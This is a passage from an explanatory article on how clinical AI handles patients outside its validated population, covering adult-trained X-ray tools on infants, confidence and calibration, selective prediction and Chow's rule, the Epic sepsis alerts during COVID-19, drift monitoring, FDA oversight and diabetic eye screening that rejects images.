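# How clinical AI should defer, hedge and escalate when it is confident about patients unlike those it was tested on

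## How a medical model can be confident and wrong outside the patients it was tested on

Clinical artificial intelligence includes software that reads scans, estimates a patient's risk from hospital records or answers medical questions in text. Much of this software also reports its confidence, which is the probability or score it gives to its own answer. In a common safety arrangement, the software handles cases where confidence is high and a clinician takes the rest. Developers check this arrangement on a validated population, meaning the kinds of patients, devices and settings on which they measured the model's accuracy. Hospitals then use the model on whichever patients arrive, and some of them may fall outside that population.

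In an invented case, parents bring a three-month-old boy with a cough to an emergency department at night. The hospital's chest X-ray model, which was validated on adults, reports "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid, the usual X-ray sign of pneumonia) with 97% confidence. The boy's lungs are clear. The pale patch on the X-ray is his thymus, an immune gland that takes up much of an infant's upper chest and shrinks with age. The hospital sends X-rays to the on-call radiologist only when the model's confidence is below 90%, so no radiologist looks at this one, and the boy starts unnecessary antibiotics.

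In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2022) tested a commercial product on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or under at a South Korean hospital. Regulators had cleared the product only for patients aged 19 or over. On a four-month-old girl's normal X-ray, it marked the thymus as consolidation and as a nodule, with an abnormality score of 88%, when the threshold for displaying a finding was 15%. Excluding findings about heart size, the software misread 238 X-rays, 81.5% of them from children aged two or under. These counts imply an error rate of about 25% in that group and about 3% in older children, for whom accuracy was close to the vendor's figure for adults. The radiologist who set the reference standard could see the software's marks, so the study, if anything, overstates the software's accuracy.

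*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies that applied unmodified adult tools to children. Of these, 18 reported worse performance, with the largest losses at age two and under. Some of the studies share patients, so they amount to fewer than 20 independent tests. Public data for improving these tools is scarce. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) counted 4,558 children among 489,743 patients in public imaging datasets, which is under 1%.

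### How patients come to differ from the validated population

A case is off-distribution when it differs from the data developers used to train and validate the model. The remedy depends on what has changed.

*Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of a model's input features that leaves the probability of a diagnosis, given those features, the same. A new scanner is the textbook example. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently to refer the patient. On scans from the type of machine used in training, it made the wrong recommendation for 55 of 997 patients, or 5.5%. On scans from another manufacturer's machine, the error rate was 46.6%. The retinas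 and diseases were of the same kind, but the layers of tissue looked different on the new scans, and the network outlined extra layers. After the team retrained the part of the system that outlines tissue, adding 152 scans from the new machine, the error rate fell to 4 of 116, or 3.4%.

Changes of equipment can also cause errors that are harder to notice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Google's mammography system in the British screening programme. The system flagged 10.9% of women for recall when the images came from a newer scanner model and 6.3% when they came from an older one by the same manufacturer. The researchers then ran it silently at 12 London sites, with a threshold they had set on images from 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other,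 where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked women from less to more suspicious just as well, with an area under the curve of 0.98 both before and after. But a given score no longer meant the same thing, and the team had to reset the threshold after about two weeks.

Disease frequency can change too. *Prevalence* is the share of patients who have the disease, and *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus (an altered lining of the gullet), treats a change in it between development and deployment as a distinct kind of shift. The arithmetic is simple and the effect is large. Suppose developers train a model on endoscopy images of which half show early cancer, and the model's confidence is accurate on that mix. A clinic then uses it on patients of whom one in 100 has cancer.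 If cancers and healthy tissue each look as they did before, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

correct odds = reported odds × (odds of disease in the clinic ÷ odds of disease in the training data)

A reported probability of 97% is odds of about 32 to 1. The odds of disease were 1 to 1 in training but are 1 to 99 in the clinic, so the reported odds must be divided by 99. That gives about 0.33, or a probability of 25%. Three out of four such alarms would be false, and no single image would reveal the problem. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) notes that a model needs recalibration after such a change and that a threshold tuned on the old mix may no longer be right. It adds that image analysis researchers commonly ignore the problem and favour measures that change with prevalence, such as accuracy.

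A model can also be wrong about a disease that no training image showed. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of the product from the Korean study, trained on 262,445 adult films to detect ten findings. One patient was a ten-year-old with a history of Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, in the first right rib. Bone tumours are not among the ten findings. The software highlighted the correct spot with a score of 73%, but labelled it consolidation, fibrosis and nodule, the closest findings on its list. The highlighting gives some help to a clinician who looks at that area, but a clinician or computer system that acts on the label would mistake a rib tumour for lung disease.

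Test sets often leave out cases that fit none of the diagnoses a model can give. The ISIC 2019 benchmark for skin lesions is an exception, with a category of "unknown" lesions that appears only in the test images. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* counts 2,047 of them among the 8,238 test images, about a quarter. Yet *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, whose method is designed to produce trustworthy confidence, excludes all 2,047 from its evaluation because the model can choose from only eight diagnoses. That is a reasonable way to compare classifiers, but it doesn't show how confident the model would be about the excluded lesions.

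Real patients can differ from the test population in more than one of these ways at once. An infant's chest film looks unfamiliar to a model trained on adults, and for some findings the correct reading of the same image also changes. A heart that spans 55% of the chest is enlarged in an adult but normal in a newborn, so this case does not meet the definition of covariate shift, in which only the inputs change. When Erdman and colleagues trained heart-size classifiers on four adult datasets and ran them on healthy children under 11, false alarms rose steadily as age fell, whichever dataset they had used for training. Matching the contrast of the children's images to the adults' did not eliminate the problem.

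### Why confidence does not measure familiarity

It would be convenient if confidence dropped whenever a patient looked strange. The way a classifier computes it gives no reason to expect that. A typical neural network first produces a raw score for each label it has learned and then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, through a function named softmax:

confidence in a label = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

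Confidence depends only on the gaps between scores. With two labels, a gap of 3.5 gives 97% confidence whether the scores are 3.5 and 0 or −10 and −13.5, even if scores as low as the last two meant that neither label suited the image. The known labels share the whole 100% because the list has no entry for "something else". A tool that scores each finding separately has a narrower form of the same limitation, because its only options are "present" and "absent". The confidence figure shows only which known label fits better, and a thymus may well resemble adult pneumonia more than it resembles a clear adult lung.

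Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 100% as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. ReLU units are a very common component that passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A network made of them divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every label's score is a linear function of the input. As the input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that stretches to infinity and stays there. Each score then changes at its own constant rate, so as long as no two labels have identical slopes in that region, one label pulls ahead of the rest and the gap grows without limit. Temperature scaling, a standard repair for overconfidence that divides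 all scores by a constant, does not help because the gap still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues note that rejecting inputs with low confidence does not help either.

The paper acknowledges that its theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot move infinitely far from the training data. An infant's X-ray is also much closer to an adult's than the theorem requires. The proof does show that this architecture has no mechanism to lower confidence as inputs become less like the training data. Other designs do, such as radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored training examples. Hein and colleagues show that these networks give every label roughly equal probability when the input is far from all of those examples.

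Calibration is the property that clinicians usually want from confidence, and it is easy to mistake for a remedy. A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with the share of answers that prove right. For a model f that gives the probability of a disease Y (1 if the patient has it, 0 if not), the condition reads:

E[Y | f(X) = α] = α, for every value α that the model gives

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of lung cancer risk, where 70% of patients with a predicted risk of 0.7 should develop the cancer within six years. This condition is about group averages, so a useless model that gave every patient the overall rate of disease would satisfy it. A model may also satisfy it for one group of patients but not the next, or for a hospital's patients as a whole while being far off for a small part of them.

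Measuring how much an estimate changes when the training data change slightly can sometimes reveal uncertainty that a model's confidence does not show. Kompa and colleagues resampled a heart disease dataset 1,000 times and trained a simple model on each sample. Two patients had broadly similar average estimated risks, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for one and 15.3 for the other. The retinal system's five separately trained networks for outlining tissue gave a similar signal, because their outlines differed strongly on the unfamiliar scanner.

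### Selective prediction and Chow's rule

Engineers know the arrangement in the infant's hospital as selective prediction: the model answers some cases and withholds its answer on the rest. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, describe it as a pair (f, g). The predictor f produces an answer. The selection function g looks at the same patient x and outputs 1 if the answer should go out and 0 if the system should abstain, that is, give no answer. Usually g is just a threshold τ on confidence, so that g(x) = 1 when confidence exceeds τ. Two quantities describe how the pair performs:

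coverage: φ = E[g(X)]

selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] ÷ φ

Here ℓ is the loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers itself, and selective risk is then the error rate among those cases. A stricter threshold normally lowers both, and the risk-coverage curve plots one against the other to show how many more cases go unanswered for each gain in accuracy. Developers can fix a maximum risk and seek the highest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) brought the approach to deep learning with a method that takes a target risk and constructs g to meet it with high probability. This guarantee assumes that patients come from a fixed distribution P, and it no longer applies if P changes.

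Where to put the threshold is an old question. C. K. Chow answered it in 1970, with a rule that Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, restate in modern form. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and let deferral, which means abstaining and passing the case to a clinician, cost d, with d below one half. If the model's answer is right with probability p, then answering has an expected cost of 1 − p and deferring has a cost of d. Answering is the cheaper course when 1 − p is at most d:

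answer if p ≥ 1 − d; otherwise defer

A hospital that considers one error as bad as ten deferrals sets d, the loss from a deferral relative to an error, at 0.1, so the model answers when it is at least 90% confident. For the infant, the expected loss from answering, calculated from the model's confidence, is 0.03. This is well below 0.1, so the model answers.

Chow's proof uses p, the true probability that the answer is right. The hospital substitutes the model's confidence, which is valid only if that confidence is calibrated for the patient's group. Suppose the model gives 97% confidence for a set of infants but is right on only 70% of them. The expected cost of answering is then 0.30, three times the cost of a deferral, so the rule picks the worse option even when applied correctly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no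 longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that knowing the probabilities exactly is impossible in practice.

The rule depends only on whether p exceeds 1 − d, so Charoenphakdee and colleagues train a set of classifiers to decide this for each label without estimating the exact value of p. This avoids some of the trouble that deep networks have with estimating probabilities. It does little for the infant, because the classifiers still learn where p crosses 1 − d from the training patients.

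Ruggieri and Pugnana's survey distinguishes two kinds of abstention. *Ambiguity rejection* means abstaining when a case lies close to the boundary between two diagnoses, and a confidence threshold does this well. *Novelty rejection* means abstaining when a case lies far from the training data. This requires an off-distribution detector, which measures how unlike the training data an input is, separately from the model's confidence. One team cited in the survey used such a detector to withhold predictions for patients younger than any in the training set.

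### A thousand patients

An ordinary performance report can miss the problem. In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs a model with a confidence threshold on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are outside the population it was validated on.

| Group | Patients | Answered by the model | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the validated population | 950 | 800 | 16 | 84.2% | 2% |
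| Outside it | 50 | 40 | 12 | 80% | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 840 | 28 | 84% | 3.3% |

The hospital's dashboard shows the bottom row, with coverage of 84% and a selective risk of 3.3%. The system looks sound, and it is for 950 of the patients. For the other 50, the model answers nearly as often but gets three in ten answers wrong. These patients make up 5% of the total and account for 43% of the errors.

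A calibration check could miss the model's lower accuracy outside the validated population. If the model attached 96.7% confidence to each of its 840 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, because 812 of them are right. But it would slightly understate its accuracy inside the validated population, where 98% of its answers are right, and overstate it by 27 percentage points outside. A small audit could miss the problem too, because a random sample of 100 patients would include only about five from outside, of whom the model would answer four and get perhaps one wrong.

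The overall selective risk also depends on the mix of patients, which the hospital does not control. If the same model were used with the same threshold at a hospital where half the patients came from outside the validated population, and the error rate in each group stayed the same, selective risk would rise from 3.3% to almost 16%.

If an error counts as 1 and a deferral as d = 0.1, the 28 errors and 160 deferrals in the table give a total loss of 44. A hospital that could recognise and defer all 50 outsiders would have 16 errors and 200 deferrals, for a loss of 36. The extra 40 deferrals reduce the total loss as long as d is below 0.3. Raising the confidence threshold for everybody is a poor substitute. If confidence does not separate the two groups, about 19 of every 20 additional deferrals will be patients from inside the tested population, on whom the model was 98% accurate.

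### Four things a model can do instead of answering outright

The word "deferral" often covers several behaviours that put the burden on different people. Each would look different in the infant's case.

When the model defers, it hands the decision to a clinician: the radiologist reads the boy's film, and the model's finding does not count as an answer. Deferring takes clinicians' time, makes the patient wait and exposes the patient to the clinician's own errors, all of which a single cost d lumps together. The extra work may also fall on unexpected staff. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of two human readers of mammograms with the AI system. Human reads before arbitration, the step in which a panel settles disputed cases, fell by 46.4%, but arbitration reads rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reader time still fell by about a third, but some services let radiographers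 do ordinary reads and not arbitration, so fewer people are available for the added work. The hospital must also keep a second reader available for cases the software cannot process. More refined schemes, which researchers call learning to defer, weigh the clinician's likely accuracy against the model's for each case.

A model hedges when it gives an answer but states its uncertainty or names several possibilities, such as "consolidation or normal thymus". Conformal prediction formalizes this by returning a set of labels instead of one. Hedging requires little from the hospital and may tell the clinician more than a bare verdict would. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 30% chance of lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably correct, but knowing about the 30% risk might entirely change the patient's care. The clinician still has to decide what to do, however,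 and may stop paying attention if every answer is qualified. A hedge based on the model's own confidence is also only as reliable as that confidence, so the model that was 97% confident about the infant would not have hedged.

Escalating a case means directing it to more urgent or more expert care. This is separate from deferral, which determines who makes the decision, and a model can do either without the other. For example, the retinal system escalates with full confidence when it recommends an urgent referral instead of a routine one. Needless escalation fills specialist clinics and frightens people, as the unadjusted mammography threshold would have done if clinicians had acted on its recommendations. Under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, can do far more harm because some retinal diseases destroy sight quickly if treatment is delayed. In its simple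 form, Chow's rule gives both mistakes equal weight.

Asking for more information postpones the decision. Kompa and colleagues suggest requesting further laboratory values when a prediction is highly uncertain, and a system could also ask a person a question. Tests take time and money, and a repeat X-ray adds radiation. More data of the same kind will not help a model that has never learned from similar patients. A second X-ray of the infant would show the same thymus to the same adult-trained network. Checking his age would be more useful and takes little effort, because his date of birth is in the hospital's records. Comparing it with the product's intended use would have sent the X-ray to a radiologist before the model computed any confidence.

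## A sepsis alarm in the first weeks of COVID-19

The infant with a cough was one unusual patient, but in spring 2020 the mix of patients in whole hospitals changed within weeks, while software that monitored patients for sepsis kept scoring them as before. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early fluids and antibiotics reduce deaths. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

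### What the score takes in and what an alert asks of staff

Epic built the first version from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record:

log odds of sepsis = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the patient, and each b is a weight set during training. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) lists demographic details, laboratory results, radiology and medication among the inputs. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes.

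The score runs from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the University of Michigan committee that oversees clinical AI, describes it in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan sent an alert at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. If the score is an accurate probability, a threshold of 6% suits a hospital that considers one missed case as bad as about 16 needless alerts (94 ÷ 6).

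At the two Houston emergency departments that Ostermayer and colleagues studied, the alert is a pop-up that interrupts a doctor or nurse who opens the patient's chart. The clinician should then reassess the patient and consider tests and treatment. An alert escalates the case, no alert leaves care unchanged, and the model has no third output. It scores everyone and, like the image classifiers described earlier, does not measure how unfamiliar a patient is. A weight for fever, for example, would add the same amount to the log odds whether the cause was a bacterium or a new virus. *Sepsis biomarkers and diagnostic tools with a focus on machine learning* describes a different design, a sepsis model called COMPOSER that checks for unfamiliar patients and faulty data to reduce false alarms.

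### More alerts from fewer patients

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. It used an alert threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day and lined up the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that date, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert on an average day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did, a 43% increase in alerts even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

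Nurses at the University of Michigan reported a volume of alerts that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable". The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the alerts as spurious and write that the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". On this account, the same inputs now implied a different likelihood of bacterial sepsis, which is a deeper change than a different mix of patients.

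The alert counts support only part of that explanation. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which sent home many of their healthier patients. If none of the patients who left had ever triggered an alert, the share with an alert would have risen from 9% to about 14% without any change in the others. Additional alerts account for the rest of the rise. But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so some alerts may have correctly identified people in danger. Those alerts could still have prompted the wrong response, because many hospitals' sepsis routines are designed for bacterial infections. Clinicians judged the alerts spurious from what they saw at the bedside. Singh, who chaired the committee that made the decision, is an author of both papers.

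### Accuracy before the pandemic

The model also had problems with ordinary patients. Andrew Wong, Singh and other Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scored higher than one without it 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

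At a threshold of 6, the model alerted on 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, but clinicians would have had to respond to about 38 flagged hospitalisations to find each one.

Much of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from how sepsis was defined and when it was considered to have begun. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained that way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use and disregarded alerts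 that came after a clinician had acted.

Epic disputed the findings. Its spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare, in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic said a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to screen widely, while attending doctors and nurses need a higher one. It also said that its customers can see the full formula, and that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients in real use. Epic is right that the threshold affects the number of false alarms, but a higher one would have missed even more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the area under the curve of 0.63, which covers every possible threshold.

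### Later tests and a second version

Further studies supported the concern that the model was following clinicians. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had tests or treatment. Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 emergency visits in Houston in 2023. The model caught 14.7% of the cases that arose within its six-hour window, and in half of the visits with both sepsis and an alert, the alert came after the sepsis began.

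Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses decision trees instead of the weighted sum and lets each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Hospitals still needed different thresholds: to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, needed 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. All four systems had used the first version for live alerts until they switched, so Michigan must have turned it back on after April 2020. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

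The second version has a limited rule for abstaining. Epic recommends disregarding its scores until a blood count is available, because they vary so much in a patient's first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before the model had a usable score. The rule only covers missing data, so it would not apply to a patient with a complete record and an unfamiliar disease.

Accuracy also depends on what researchers count as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Using each patient's highest score, as many studies do, gave an area under the curve of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. Assessing predictions hour by hour through each stay, which is closer to what a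 nurse experiences during a shift, gave 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

### Deferring for every patient at once

In the notation of selective prediction, the Michigan committee set g(x) = 0 for every patient x. Coverage fell from 100% to zero, and clinicians went back to recognising sepsis without the model. The committee based its decision on evidence about the whole group of patients, without relying on the model's own score or any test of how closely each patient resembled earlier ones.

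People can make this kind of decision only when a change is large enough for them to notice. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the 50 outsiders would hardly change a hospital-wide alert rate. Switching the model off also removes alerts for patients with ordinary bacterial sepsis, on whom it may work as well as before. At Michigan that loss was probably modest, because on pre-pandemic patients the model had found only a third of cases and had identified few that clinicians had not treated promptly. A hospital with a better model would lose more useful alerts. Raising the threshold would have been a milder way to reduce the number of alerts, but it would have left the model's ranking of patients unchanged. That ranking was part of the problem if fever had become a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis.

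### Charting the model's behaviour

Nurses raised the alarm at Michigan. A hospital can also keep charts that prompt the same decision. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend control charts, a tool from industrial quality control. The chart follows a number over time and marks the limits of its normal range. When the number crosses a limit, staff look for the cause. A simple version sets the limits from a quiet period:

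limits = average ± 3 × standard deviation

Wong and colleagues' weekly figures for the 24 hospitals can be used for a test in hindsight. The limits below come from the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case.

| Daily figure | Average before COVID-19 | Limit | First week beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,194 | below 9,854 | days 0–6 (9,830) |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9.0% | above 10.3% | days 7–13 (10.6%) |
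| Number of alerts | 921 | above 1,047 | days 21–27 (1,363) |

The share of patients with an alert crosses its limit two weeks before the number of alerts does, because a fall in patients at first kept the count from rising. In the second week the hospitals had slightly fewer alerts than usual but far fewer patients. A single hospital's figures would be noisier than these combined ones, so its limits would have to be wider.

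Gradual changes call for a different chart. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010. On patients from 2017–2019 it produced about one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 patients. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, can detect a small but lasting change of this sort by adding up deviations that would each look harmless:

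Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest value, μ is the usual average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when S passes a set limit. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that predicts blood pressure. The relationship between inputs and outcome changed at the 30th patient, and the chart raised an alarm at the 35th. A tighter limit would shorten the delay but produce more false alarms.

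Hospitals can chart a model's inputs and alert rate on the same day, but these figures show only that something has changed. A higher alert rate may be correct if more patients are ill. To find out whether the model has become less accurate, a hospital needs to compare the model's predictions with patients' outcomes.

### Why outcomes arrive late and change with treatment

A model's predictions of 30-day survival cannot be fully checked for a month, so Feng and colleagues suggest also tracking an earlier result, such as survival at five days. Meanwhile, the hospital may be exposing patients to a faulty model. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) treats limiting that exposure as a possible aim of monitoring, alongside measuring performance. That is a reason to pause a model when its alert rate changes greatly, without waiting for outcomes.

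Treatment also changes the outcomes used to judge a model. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would develop a serious complication without treatment. If staff respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of these complications, only 20 of the 100 alerts will appear correct in the records, although 40 were. If another 20 patients develop the complication without an alert, the model's sensitivity will appear to be 50% (20 of 40) when it is really 67% (40 of 60). A hospital that relied on these records might switch off a model whose alerts were helping staff prevent complications.

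Researchers usually identify sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, and the patient may then count as a sepsis case, making the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although the sepsis rate at their hospitals did not change after the new version arrived.

Hospitals could get an unbiased figure by hiding the model's output for a random set of patients, but those patients might receive worse care. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction instead:

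true share of alerts that are right = observed share − (effect of the model on the outcome rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, the model lowers the rate of complications by 20 in 1,000, an effect of −0.02, and flags a tenth of patients. The corrected share is 0.20 + 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.40. The method worked in simulations. It requires a good estimate of how much the treatment helps, which depends on the assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced both who got treated and how they fared. No one can fully test that assumption. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet fit a score updated every 15 minutes.

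### The FDA's questions about performance in use

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, asked about monitoring AI devices after deployment. The agency observed that developers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked which measures hospitals and companies use, where their data come from and how clinicians' habits affect performance. It also asked what should trigger a closer evaluation and how organisations define and respond to a decline in performance, and these two questions apply directly to Michigan's situation. The document was for discussion only and proposed no rules. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

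Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three of them on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued another discussion paper, on devices that use generative AI, and again asked about monitoring after sale. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach in principle. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

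The agency has also begun to pay for monitoring infrastructure. In *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, Yesil (2026) reports that there are more than 1,600 authorised AI devices and that regulators have no central way to track them once hospitals start using them. The agency gave the contract to ECRI, a nonprofit, which is looking for hospitals to help develop an evaluation method. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advises hospitals to decide, when they buy a device, how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take it offline.

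## Eye screening that refuses unsuitable images and patients

The Michigan committee switched its sepsis model off for every patient at once, but two systems for diabetic eye disease turn away individual cases. Both use fixed rules that do not depend on the model's confidence in a diagnosis. One is a Google system that nurses tried out in Thailand, and the other is IDx-DR, an American product now sold as LumineticsCore. They screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early.

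### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses at local clinics photograph patients' retinas and send the images to specialists elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that before Google's system arrived, most nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but did not know how to grade its severity. They emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and the ophthalmologist usually replied one or two weeks later. Some sent suspicious images by instant message, but the answer still usually took days.

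Google's team equipped 11 clinics with a system that could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes. Over eight months, the researchers interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients, while a parallel study measured the system's accuracy. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain standard. In the clinics, it rejected more than a fifth of images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* puts the rejection rate in Thai screening at 8% to 39%.

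Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Retinal cameras work best in a dark room, where the pupil opens wide, because a narrow pupil can leave dark areas in the picture. Eye drops also widen the pupil, but *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* notes that restrictive policies keep field workers in low- and middle-income countries from using them routinely. It cites a drop of about 20% in the proportion of usable images when workers photograph undilated pupils with handheld cameras.

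Clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses resented these referrals when they believed the eye was healthy, and some lost time retaking or editing photographs. Slow internet connections added to the wait. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

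The quality rule therefore sent many people to the scarcest staff in the system, and either a bright room or a diseased eye could trigger it. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that Google's team responded by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, so that only patients who needed an examination had to travel. This works because clinicians can sometimes read a photograph that the software cannot. The review takes some of a specialist's time, but the original rule could make a patient miss a day's work.

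In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested the system at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) received a referral. That total combines patients with disease, unusable images or poor eyesight, so it does not show how many referrals came from the quality rule alone.

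Retina specialists reread every image in that study as a safety measure. The system caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy and the specialists caught 84.8%, with almost identical false-alarm rates. Specialists who receive rejected images can therefore miss disease too, probably more often when the photograph is poor. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, lists benefits that remain unproven, including better attendance at referral appointments and more consistent decisions about which images are unusable.

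### Who may take the IDx-DR test

IDx-DR has more rules, and staff apply most of them before taking a photograph. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, has reported that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

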